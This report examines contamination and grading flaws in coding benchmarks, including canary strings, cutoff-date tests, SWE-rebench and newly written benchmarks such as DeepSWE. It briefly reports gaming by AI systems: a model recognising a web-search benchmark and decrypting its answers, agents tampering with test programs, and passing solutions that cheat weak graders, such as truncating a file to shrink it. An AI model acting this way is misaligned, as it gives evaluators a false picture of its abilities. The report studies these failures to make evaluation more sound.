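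Before training, developers clean the text they have collected. They may strip comments, licence notices and strings of random characters from code, because a model learns little about programming from them. If they do this before searching for canaries, they delete the canary too, and the search misses the file that contained it.

A filter that removes the canary string but leaves the rest of the document is worse than no filter, because the developer believes that the benchmark is gone. An auditor who asks the model for the string won't get it and may conclude the same. The developer can easily prevent this by searching for canaries before changing anything else and removing the whole document, not just the line with the string. But outsiders can't verify the order of the steps unless the developer describes them.

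### The original fix in the public repository

Filtering for canaries also can't remove the source material of adapted coding tasks. Even if every SWE-bench file carried a canary and every developer removed every marked file, the fix for the Astropy bug would remain, unmarked, in Astropy's own repository. Evaluators rarely discuss this problem. In the audit by Angulo and colleagues, only 11% of the 38 documents mentioned leaks from a benchmark's source material, and none fully reported how the testers had dealt with them.

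Adding canary strings to the original code would not help much. The benchmark's makers would first have to persuade Astropy's maintainers to put one in their files. An AI developer that respected it would then have to exclude those files from all training, even though companies want their models to know popular projects well.

SWE-bench lists the number of each pull request, so a developer could easily delete all 2,294 fixes from the training data, but every later version of the projects would still contain the corrected code. To keep a model from seeing any of it, the developer would have to train only on versions from before the oldest task. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, so the model would learn a badly outdated Django.

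Anthropic searched Claude Opus 4.5's training data for canary strings, but OpenAI still cites the model as an example of contamination on SWE-bench Verified. Even if Anthropic's filter removed every file marked with a canary, the result might have been the same.

### What an auditor can conclude from the string

Auditors can't establish whether a model trained on the tasks by checking whether it reproduces the canary, though they are often tempted to draw a conclusion either way.

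A model can learn a canary string from a page that merely quotes it, and Zhang and colleagues warn of such false alarms. Knowing the string may still suggest contamination, though. The easiest way to remove benchmark data is to drop every document with a canary, so a model that knows the string probably comes from a developer who didn't do this, and the tasks may well have entered the training data along with the pages that quote the string. This argument is plausible for a company that has no other filter, but weaker for Google, which lets the string through on purpose and tries to catch the tasks by other means.

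A model's failure to recognize a benchmark is also ambiguous, partly because the answer depends on how the auditor asks. In an informal test of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the tester first wrote the benchmark's name as "BIG-BENCH", and the model described a set of tests that doesn't exist. With the correct spelling, "BIG-bench", it usually recognized the benchmark. An auditor who tried only the capitalized name could have mistaken the model's sensitivity to spelling for evidence about its training data.

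*Unmasking the Secret Code* shows the same problem under controlled conditions. Its researchers planted secrets, and how much they could recover depended heavily on the design of the audit. They recommend comparing tests in which the secret is visible in the prompt, hidden, or replaced by another.

A calculation shows how much an auditor should change their mind after such a test. All numbers in this example are invented. Before the test, the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model trained on the benchmark's tasks. If it did, it has an 80% chance of reproducing the string. If it didn't, the chance is 30%, because it may have learned the string from other pages. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, then gives:

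P(trained on the tasks, if it reproduces the string) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

P(trained on the tasks, if it stays silent) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 22%

The same result is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary models, half of which trained on the tasks.

| | Reproduce the string | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tasks | 400 | 100 | 500 |
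| Did not train on the tasks | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Share that trained on the tasks | 73% | 22% | 50% |

Whether a model reproduces the canary string is evidence of whether it trained on the tasks, but not proof. More than a quarter of the models that reproduce the string never trained on the tasks, and more than a fifth of the models that don't reproduce it did.

The result depends heavily on the 30% figure, the chance that a model not trained on the tasks reproduces the string anyway. If a benchmark has its own canary that is rarely quoted elsewhere, an auditor might lower this figure to 2%. Reproducing the string would then raise the probability that the model was trained on the tasks from 50% to 98%. Failing to reproduce it would lower the probability to 17%, not much below the earlier 22%, because a fifth of contaminated models still don't reproduce the string.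 If a developer ignores canaries and collects every blog post that quotes one, the figure might be 75%, and reproducing the string would raise the probability only from 50% to 52%.

With adapted tasks, a model that never trained on the benchmark's files may still have seen the fix in the original repository. The auditor therefore also has to decide whether to test for exposure to the files or to the fix. If the auditor wants to know whether the model has seen the fix, and having seen it makes the model no more likely to reproduce the canary string, the estimate stays at 50% whatever the model answers.

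### When a canary is still worth adding

Even so, a benchmark maker has little reason to leave the canary out. Adding it takes minutes, and it is useful as soon as one developer searches for it. Anthropic says it can filter on Terminal-Bench's canaries. If developers who ignore canaries now change their policy, they can still use a string added today to remove the marked files from a later model's training data.

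A canary with its own random part also gives fairly clear evidence that a newly written task has leaked, as long as few other pages quote the canary.

### Encryption, passwords and licences

Jacovi and colleagues recommend publishing test files in a password-protected archive, such as a zip file, with the password next to it, so that crawlers can't collect readable tasks. The encryption can be simple because it only has to stop automatic collection. Researchers can still open the archive in a few seconds.

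The protection ends if the same data appears in readable form somewhere else. Jacovi and colleagues therefore ask websites that host datasets not to display test data in their online viewers. They also warn about few-shot prompts, which are solved examples that a tester puts before the task to show the model what to do. Papers and online demos often print these prompts in plain text, and other researchers reuse them, so Jacovi and colleagues consider them compromised. A benchmark maker who wants to show what the tasks look like should choose a few examples and stop using them for scoring.

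To stop users from reposting the decrypted files, they suggest a licence with a "no derivatives" clause, such as the Creative Commons licence CC BY-ND 4.0, which forbids sharing adapted versions. They believe this makes it illegal to redistribute the data unencrypted. That reading is uncertain, because the licence also lets users change a work's format, and a court might count decryption as a format change. A benchmark maker who relies on this licence should state that users may not post readable copies. Even then, the licence only gives the maker grounds to ask for a copy's removal, and a crawler may already have collected it.

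If a canary appears only in files inside an encrypted archive, ordinary crawlers never collect the string, and a model that reproduces it has probably trained on a copy that someone decrypted. This reduces the false alarms that make the BIG-bench string hard to interpret.

All of these measures depend on developers being honest. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the problem of cheating to other researchers, since anyone who wants to train on the tasks can use the published password. Capable models can also get around encryption during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

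An encrypted archive also leaves the original source exposed. Jacovi and colleagues advise avoiding test data that appears on the internet together with its solution. Makers of adapted coding tasks can't do this because they take both the problem and the solution from public repositories. They can only choose fixes so recent that the model could not have trained on them.

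## Testing on tasks newer than the training data

A model can't remember a bug fix written after its developer finished collecting training data, so some testers score a model only on tasks dated after that cutoff. Others also test it on older tasks and look for a sudden fall in the pass rate at the cutoff, which suggests that the model remembered some of the older solutions. Jimenez and colleagues made this comparison on SWE-bench in 2023, but the models solved too few tasks for a fall to show.

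A task counts as new only if its solution became public after the model's training cutoff, and solutions can be public long before a benchmark comes out. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on DebugBench, a debugging benchmark released after the training cutoff of every model in the study. But DebugBench uses problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews, so the models may have already trained on those problems and their solutions.

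### Old and new problems for GPT-4

In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training cutoff was September 2021. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) made the same comparison on a much larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They treated the cutoff as a natural experiment because it separates problems the model has probably seen from those it probably hasn't, without researchers having to control the training.

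The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the same training cutoff, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also used 765 older and 72 newer puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. On Codeforces, the models wrote code and got partial credit for each test case it passed. On Project Euler, the models had to give the answer itself, usually a single number.

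Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. A problem with many mentions probably has many published solutions, so a model that relies on memory should do better on popular problems, but only those from before the cutoff, because newer problems became popular too late to affect the training data. They separated popularity from difficulty with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

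The table shows how much the odds of success (successes divided by failures) changed with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's mentions.

| Model and source | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | +4.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Codeforces | +2.5% | +1.4% (not significant) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | +47.8% | No puzzle solved |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Project Euler | +27.7% (not significant) | No puzzle solved |

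For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the link between a problem's popularity and the model's success disappeared for problems newer than the training cutoff. This is better evidence of contamination than a fall in scores alone, because harder new problems would lower scores but wouldn't obviously stop popularity from mattering. The smaller number of newer problems doesn't explain the change either, since the 95% confidence interval for them runs from −1.4% to +1.4%, well below the earlier 4.5%. Project Euler is weaker evidence than its large percentages suggest, because neither model solved any of the newer puzzles, which left no successes to link to popularity.

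Some of the findings are less clear evidence of contamination. When Roberts and colleagues gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, the models did no better on popular problems, even those from before the cutoff. The researchers counted mentions of each problem in mid-2023, when the newer problems had had less time to collect them, so the counts for older and newer problems may not be fully comparable. They also acknowledge that some unknown factor could have influenced both the models' exposure to the problems and their performance.

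### LiveCodeBench

Roberts and colleagues collected their problems once, while *LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps adding problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It records each contest's date, so testers can choose problems from after a model's cutoff. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), for example, reports that DeepSeek's model, with a cutoff before November 2023, solved 43.4% of the problems from December 2023 to June 2024.

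Comparing scores by problem publication date also revealed some suspicious drops. An earlier DeepSeek coding model with 33 billion parameters did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release. GPT-4o's scores dropped on LeetCode problems published from November 2023, its official cutoff. Other models showed no comparable change, so the drops were probably not just due to harder problems.

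Both models' scores stayed fairly smooth on the other two websites. If the models had memorized solutions, they had done so mainly for LeetCode problems, perhaps because programmers preparing for interviews post so many solutions to them. DeepSeek's developers had already reported in *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) that their models scored higher on LeetCode contests from July and August, and said they couldn't rule out contamination. But GPT-4 Turbo also scored higher on those contests, so part of the reason may be that they were easier.

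### Collecting recent bug fixes

Repository issues take more work to turn into benchmark tasks than contest problems do, because each project needs its own software environment to run its tests. The SWE-bench researchers configured 12 projects by hand, which would be too slow for a benchmark that needs a steady supply of new tasks.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues at Nebius, a cloud computing company, automated the collection of tasks in *SWE-rebench* (2025). They started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories written mostly in Python, and kept merged pull requests that resolved a single issue, changed both code and tests, and affected no more than 15 files. For the remaining 153,400, a language model read the project's documentation, wrote installation instructions and revised them if the installation failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the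 repositories. The software then ran the tests with and without the developers' fix, much as SWE-bench did, and kept 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

There were too many tasks for people to screen by hand, as they had for SWE-bench Verified, so Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on the SWE-bench Verified ratings to predict whether an issue was clear and its tests were fair. The model was a poor substitute for human screening. It judged clarity correctly in 79% of the 413 examples they used to check it, but 329 of these had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done just as well. Its accuracy on the fairness of the tests was 67%.

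The team published the 21,336 tasks, mainly for training agents, and built a separate leaderboard from 294 of them. For the leaderboard, the team gives every model the same simple agent program and runs each model five times on each task. If a test includes issues from before the model's release, the team marks the result as potentially contaminated.

In the first comparison, only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on tasks from March and April 2025 than on tasks from January 2025, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. With so few tasks, this drop could easily be chance. The five runs show how much a model's results vary on the same tasks, but not how much they depend on which tasks came up in each period.

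Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 make a more interesting comparison, because they faced the same tasks.

| Tasks | December 2024 version | March 2025 version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.2% | 39.7% | +4.5 points |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 19.1% | 21.7% | +2.6 points |
| SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | 21.9% | 21.3% | −0.6 points |

The newer version improved most on the oldest tasks and not at all on the newest. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the last two changes are small enough to be noise. Both versions score much higher on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-rebench, and this gap is harder to interpret. Badertdinov and colleagues suspect contamination, but they also note that their automatic process lets some vague or unsolvable tasks into SWE-rebench, which lowers scores there.

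Adamenko, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-MERA*, describe a similar system designed to run every month. For the first five months of 2025, they found about 55,000 closed issues that each matched exactly one pull request. About 30,000 of these had suitable changes to both code and tests, 9,000 belonged to projects that the software could install, and 1,500 ran correctly from start to finish. A language model then rated the tasks and their tests, and about 300 remained. An automated benchmark therefore samples only projects that are easy to install.

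The benchmark's website has a slider that lets users change the period and look for drops in scores. The best model at launch, DeepSeek-R1, solved 27.8% of the 2025 tasks on the first attempt. DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on its output did better on tasks from 2024, but the other eight models did not. DeepSeek-R1's training data may have included some of the 2024 fixes, and its output may have carried traces of them into the smaller model, but Adamenko and colleagues don't test that explanation.

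SWE-bench-Live applies the same approach, with maintainers who add recent GitHub issues to the benchmark.

### SWE-rebench in 2026

SWE-rebench has continued to grow. Andriushchenko's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026), a dataset page by one of the benchmark's developers, lists 860 Python tasks by month as of June 2026. Experiments that alter older repositories also use recent SWE-rebench tasks as a control.

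In April 2026, the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard showed results for 57 tasks from February. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3%, GPT-5.2 solved 64.4%, and GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each solved 62.8%. One task is worth about 1.8 points, so the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is less than a task and a half, which is too small to be much evidence that one model is better than the other.

The team has since moved to larger, less frequent batches, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. It describes an update with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. The news website TheWinCentral reports that GPT-5.5 solved more SWE-rebench tasks than Claude Opus 4.8. Larger batches should make such comparisons more reliable, but the tasks are older by the time the results come out.

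Scores from different months are not comparable, even for the same model. Kimi K2.5 solved 37.9% of the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% of the February tasks. Between the two rounds, the team had removed worked examples from the prompt and dropped the limit of 80 steps per task. It had also begun to give models the names of functions that the hidden tests call, for tasks where a correct solution might otherwise fail by using different names. These changes probably made the test fairer, but nobody can tell how much of the 20-point rise they caused and how much came from easier tasks. A shift of this size between months could hide a drop in a model's score after its training cutoff, or be mistaken for one.

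### Other reasons for a fall

Newer tasks may be harder, which could lower a model's score even if the testing procedure stays the same. *LeetCodeDataset* (2025) applies LiveCodeBench's method to 256 LeetCode problems released after July 1, 2024. DeepSeek-V3 solved 78% of the easy problems, 32% of the medium ones and 14% of the hard ones. At those rates, replacing a tenth of the problems, all easy, with hard ones would lower the model's overall score by about six points without any contamination.

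*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for this with control models whose cutoffs are later than the newest problem in the comparison. In an invented example, a model with a July 2024 cutoff solves 60% of the problems from before that date and 45% of those from after it. A control model with a 2025 cutoff solves 70% and 60% of the same problems. Both sets of problems predate the control model's cutoff, so its 10-point fall suggests that the later problems are harder. The first model fell by 15 points, and the extra five may come from its memory of the earlier problems.

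The correction is imperfect because the control models may have trained on all of the problems. If they memorized solutions to the hard ones, their scores will fall less than the difficulty alone would cause, and subtracting this smaller drop will make the other model look more contaminated than it is. Models with training cutoffs before the oldest problem would avoid this, but they are often too weak to solve many of the problems.

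The researchers applied the method to a version of DeepSeek-V3 with a July 2024 cutoff and estimated an effect of 5.1 points (confidence interval −1.3 to 11.5). They repeated the calculation for other months, where a training cutoff should have no effect, and got larger estimates for April 2024 (7.9 points) and May 2024 (10.3 points). The researchers think solutions to contests from that spring may have been spread unevenly through the training data, but they don't claim to have detected contamination.

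Contamination may rarely produce a sudden drop in scores at the training cutoff. People keep posting solutions for months after a contest, so training data collected up to July will contain many solutions to problems from January and few to problems from June. The benefit of memory would then fade before the cutoff. It can also continue after the official cutoff. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of later data. They suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have seen even more, which could explain why a problem's popularity still had a slight, statistically uncertain effect on the model's results for newer Codeforces problems.

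Outsiders also have to trust the developer's stated cutoff. Developers often give only a month, and some give no date. SWE-rebench avoids the problem by using the release date, which is public and always later than the original training. This is safer, but it also flags results that are probably clean. The version of GPT-5.4 on the leaderboard dates from March 5, 2026, so the rule flags its result on the February tasks, although OpenAI was probably no longer collecting training data in the last days before the release.

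### Old code in new repositories

A repository can be newer than a model and still contain code that the model has seen. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* cites a study by Cao and colleagues which found that using more recent data may not be effective against contamination. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *BenchChecker*.

BenchChecker is a method for detecting contaminated bug-fixing tasks from a model's written answers, without access to its training data or internal probabilities. It first tests whether the model can recall code from the repository. It looks for code patterns that occur repeatedly in the repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. It then gives the model the code before that word, collects many continuations, and checks whether any of them contains the word.

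A model will sometimes guess the word by luck, so the researchers compare the number of hits with what they would expect from a repository the model hasn't seen. If a model guesses right on 10% of such prompts, an auditor who tries 20 should expect two hits, and five or more would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues treat a repository as probably known when this probability is below 5%, and they give more weight to words that are especially rare or hard to predict.

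For a bug-fixing task, BenchChecker then checks whether the fix is still in the last version of the repository before the model's training cutoff. It compares the code and, if the result is unclear, runs the task's tests. If the repository is known and the fix is there, the model has probably trained on the fix. The researchers checked this reasoning on three open models by searching The Stack v2, a public collection of training code. The full method flagged nearly all the contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks and about a tenth or less of the clean ones. It can't detect leaks through discussions of a bug, because it examines only code.

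Wu and colleagues also applied the repository test to RepoBench, a benchmark in which a model predicts the next line of code in a project. They used 580 repositories created between October 6 and December 31, 2023, and tested three models whose reported cutoffs were before, at or shortly after the start of this period. They report strong signs of memorization in about 15% of the repositories, but their counts work out to 12% to 14% (78 repositories for Code Llama, 82 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o).

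Some of these may be false alarms, since a 5% threshold could flag up to about 29 of 580 unfamiliar repositories by chance. DeepSeek's model could also have trained on repositories from October 2023, because DeepSeek gives its cutoff only as before November. But overlapping dates can't be the main explanation, because Meta released Code Llama in August 2023, before any of the repositories existed, and the test flagged about as many for it as for the other two models.

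Reused code is more likely. Programmers start projects from templates, copy libraries into their own repositories and upload old work under a new name. The test flagged one repository for all three models, a bundle of Java projects written for teaching. Someone had uploaded a similar collection to GitHub under the same name in 2018. When Wu and colleagues checked the method on repositories too new to be in The Stack v2, they traced 90% of the false alarms to reused code.

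This is a more serious problem for RepoBench than for benchmarks of bug fixes. A model trained on the 2018 project may have memorized the exact line it has to predict. But a repository's old code doesn't show how its developers fixed a new bug, unless they copied the fix from another project. Wu and colleagues found that models predicted lines correctly up to 60% more often in repositories they seemed to have been trained on. Copied template code is also easier to predict than original code, though, so memorization may not explain the whole difference.

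### How a recent fix becomes training data

A new task can become contaminated when later models are trained. A fix merged in February 2026 is a fair test for a model whose training data ends in December 2025. Its successor, with a cutoff in June 2026, may have trained on the corrected code even if nobody turned the fix into a benchmark task. Wu and colleagues found all 12 SWE-bench Verified repositories in The Stack v2, along with 79% of the benchmark's fixes.

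Benchmark makers speed this up when they publish their tasks. Each SWE-rebench task comes with an issue, its fix, its tests and a working environment, which makes it convenient training material. The makers therefore have to keep collecting new tasks and retest older models on them to compare those models with newer ones. On the SWE-rebench leaderboard in April 2026, 63 of the 97 entries had no score for the February tasks because the team had not run those models on them.

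A newly written task differs from a recent one because its authors write the solution for the benchmark and never merge it into a public project. The solution can still leak if they publish it, but a model won't learn it from newer versions of the original project.

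## Writing new tasks instead of adapting commits and pull requests

Some benchmark makers now write their own tasks instead of collecting fixes from public repositories. They do this partly to avoid contamination, since the answers to adapted tasks are already public, and partly to grade solutions more fairly. Programmers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, not to grade every possible solution. Someone who writes a task from scratch can design tests that any correct solution should pass.

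### Pull-request tests as graders

Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data, designed SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, with longer and more realistic tasks that still come from the change histories of existing projects. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of flawed tests, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks and withdrew its recommendation.

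An automatic filter compared each task's instructions, tests and attempted solutions, and flagged 286 tasks that might be broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its own environment, where they could run tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers classified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

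Some of the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, or whole features that nobody could have inferred from them. Others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. In a few tasks, the instructions contradicted the tests. One asks the model to convert table-of-contents entries into text. The instructions show an entry that begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two. Following the instructions therefore leads to failure, but a model that remembers the project's original code would write two spaces and pass. Memory gives the same advantage in the Django task with the unmentioned `edit_only` parameter.

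OpenAI says these flaws arise because programmers write pull requests for colleagues who can ask questions, so the description, code and tests don't always match. It now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. OpenAI has an interest in finding such flaws, since its own models lose points when a test rejects correct work, but a team that included one of SWE-Bench Pro's original authors found similar problems.

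In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, that team (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. In 247 of these 480 tasks, the main fault was in the grading software or the environment. The other 233 make up 32% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams may not have picked the same tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original version nor the fix had to solve the task from the new text alone.

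Careful editing can therefore make adapted tasks much fairer. Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks, or 99.4%. But the fixes were published before the models existed, and editing can't change that. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure stops agents from looking up a fix during the test but not from remembering it, so nobody knows how much of the 99.4% comes from memory.

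### How DeepSWE works

Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks cover 91 active open-source repositories, so at least 69 repositories supply only one task each. Knowing one project well therefore helps a model much less than knowing Django does in SWE-bench Verified.

Each task starts from a fixed version of a real project and asks for something the project doesn't yet do. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* (2026) gives an example from ABS, a small programming language. ABS programmers can already select part of a list by giving a start and an end. The task is to add a third number, the step, so that `[10, 20, 30, 40][0:4:2]` returns every second item, 10 and 30. The description is brief, but DeepSWE's solutions have about 5.5 times as many lines of code as SWE-Bench Pro's.

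Datacurve wrote the reference solution from scratch and never offered it to the project. The grader's tests check what the finished program does, without using the reference solution. Datacurve intends them to accept any correct solution, whatever its names or structure. In the ABS task, for example, the tests run pieces of ABS code and compare the results.

To compare its graders with those of SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve had an AI model judge solutions to both benchmarks. The judge disagreed with 32% of SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts and 1.4% of DeepSWE's. The 32% is consistent with OpenAI's audit, although the audit counted tasks rather than verdicts. The 1.4% deserves more caution, because Datacurve was assessing its own benchmark and the judge was a model. If the judge and the test author both miss an edge case, they will both accept a solution that fails on it, which counts as agreement.

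### Outside audits and Datacurve's revision

For *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) submitted each of the 113 reference solutions to its own grader a few days after the release. In the first run, all of them failed. Kim suspected the test setup, found a missing component and ran the check again. This time four solutions failed, and they failed again when Kim tested them one at a time. The cause could be a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in outside software since Datacurve built the environment. The whole check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

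Datacurve published a revised version two weeks later. According to the announcement, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve fixed problems caused by changes in outside software and removed unreliable tests. These were two of the suspected causes of the problems in Kim's four tasks, though the announcement doesn't establish what went wrong in them. Datacurve also moved grading to a separate environment so that an agent can't pass by tampering with the test program. Most scores changed by only a few points, with GPT-5.5's best score falling from 70% to 67%. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rose from 28% to 37%.

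A grader must also reject incomplete work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, removed one block of changes at a time from DeepSWE's reference solutions and graded what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. The researchers had excluded the other seven tasks because the complete solution did not get full marks in their setup or its results varied between runs. They still consider DeepSWE's graders the strongest of the official ones they examined.

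This result doesn't directly contradict the 1.4%. Agents may never leave out the exact blocks the researchers removed, and some blocks may matter little, for example if they contain only documentation. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence by auditing solutions that agents submitted. Their AI auditor compares each passing solution with the task description and writes a test for anything that looks wrong. The test counts only if the reference solution passes and the agent's solution fails. A second AI agent then checks that the description requires the tested behavior.

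One of the faulty solutions was for the ABS task. ABS programs can also use a slice to replace items in a list. This solution copied the new values in one by one, which fails when they come from the same list. If `a` is [1, 2, 3], the line `a[::-1] = a` should reverse it to [3, 2, 1], but the solution overwrites the 3 before copying it and ends with [1, 2, 1]. DeepSWE's tests used only separate lists, so they missed the error. In another task, an agent made a compressed file smaller by cutting off its end. The file was no longer valid, but the test compared only the sizes.

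Across DeepSWE and four other benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%). DeepSWE's own rate could be well above or below this average. But their examples come from real agents, and together with the 36 tasks that accept incomplete solutions, they suggest that 1.4% is closer to a lower limit than a good estimate of the error rate.

These errors matter more as scores get closer together. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that tracks published results, lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% on Datacurve's leaderboard in September 2026. Meta has since reported 79.0% for Muse Wonder Full, Google 77.9% for Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The companies ran these tests themselves, and their settings may differ from Datacurve's. One task is worth about 0.9 points, so one faulty grader could reverse the order of two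 neighboring models.

### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. It tests whether a project's maintainers would merge a solution, as well as whether the solution works. More than 20 maintainers created 150 tasks for 36 repositories that they look after, and each task took over 40 hours. To find gaps in the grading, the authors tried to earn a passing score with deliberately bad solutions. They also wrote alternative valid solutions to check that the grader would accept them.

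A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential. Otherwise it receives points for each criterion it meets, including some about style and readability. Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model at launch in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

In one task, the agent has to create a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. A human reviewer might well object to this. But the instructions only ask the agent to use the function for every warning message, so it has to guess how strict the maintainer is. A model that knows the project's style from its training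 data may guess better.

FrontierCode is also only partly new in the sense that DeepSWE is new. Its maintainers chose some tasks from chains of existing pull requests and based others on freely written requests. Parts of the solutions to the pull-request tasks may therefore already be public, even though Cognition keeps the benchmark's files private.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines unpublished solutions with a large held-out set. The researchers work for Toptal, a network of freelance specialists, and had its engineers write 100 tasks for 87 open-source projects. The engineers could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public. They could use AI to set up the environment, but not to come up with the task or its solution. The median description is 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines.

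The software that builds each task runs Kim's check automatically. It accepts the task only if the reference solution gets full marks and the project gets zero both when unchanged and when only a comment is added. For 35 tasks, the team also wrote alternative solutions that the grader must accept, and for 30 tasks it wrote cheating solutions that the grader must reject, such as code that recognizes the test inputs.

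Graders award partial credit using weighted criteria, with weights that add up to 1. If a solution fails a check that the author marked as essential, its score cannot exceed a limit set by the author. For example, a solution that meets criteria worth 0.85 but fails such a check receives 0.60 if that is the limit. In 14 tasks, some violations reduce the score to zero, such as when the agent changes the project's own tests.

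In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 40.0%. These scores include partial credit, and only 26.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts earned full marks.

| | DeepSWE | FrontierCode | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 113 | 150 | 100 |
| Repositories | 91 | 36 | 87 |
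| Origin of the tasks | New features, never merged | Chains of pull requests and maintainers' requests | Changes that the authors had to keep unpublished |
| Scoring | Pass or fail | Zero if an essential check fails, otherwise weighted | Partial credit with limits |
| Published tasks | All | None | 24 |

### What "contamination-free" means

According to Kim, Datacurve presented DeepSWE as contamination-free at its launch. Datacurve called it "contamination-resistant" for a 2026 conference talk, and Epoch AI writes that the design "limits training contamination". These softer descriptions are more accurate, because "contamination-free" applies only to the solutions on the day of release. It doesn't cover other information about the task that a model may have been trained on by then, or anything it may be trained on later.

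The evidence that the solutions were new at release is good but incomplete. Kim checked one task and found no trace of the requested feature in the project's code, issues or pull requests. Datacurve searched the original repositories in June for anything resembling its solutions and found nothing. It was checking whether agents could have found answers in a project's later history, but the result also supports the claim that the solutions were original. The search would miss similar code in modified copies of the repositories or in unrelated projects.

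Even if a solution is new, the surrounding code usually isn't. Vrdoljak and colleagues say that their repositories are probably in the models' training data. They used recent versions of the projects, including 82 from August or September 2026, but most of a mature project's code is much older than its latest version. The ABS task also asks for a slice feature that Python has had for years, with the same notation, so a model can know exactly how it should behave without having seen any solution for ABS. That is ordinary programming knowledge, but it makes the task more familiar than the word "original" suggests.

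The problem itself may be public too. Some ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks come from issues that users reported long ago and nobody resolved. The reference solution is new, but people may have discussed possible approaches under the issue for years. The paper also says that authors could propose a change they "have shipped", which seems to conflict with the rule that the change must be unpublished. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared all their tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates, but this comparison would not have found a match in an ordinary repository.

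Once a new task is published, it becomes more likely over time to appear in training data, much as a recent bug fix does. Datacurve publishes DeepSWE's reference solutions and hidden tests, along with records of the agents' runs, which include working solutions by other models. The maintainers of an original project may also add the requested feature themselves, and Vrdoljak and colleagues watch the projects for such changes.

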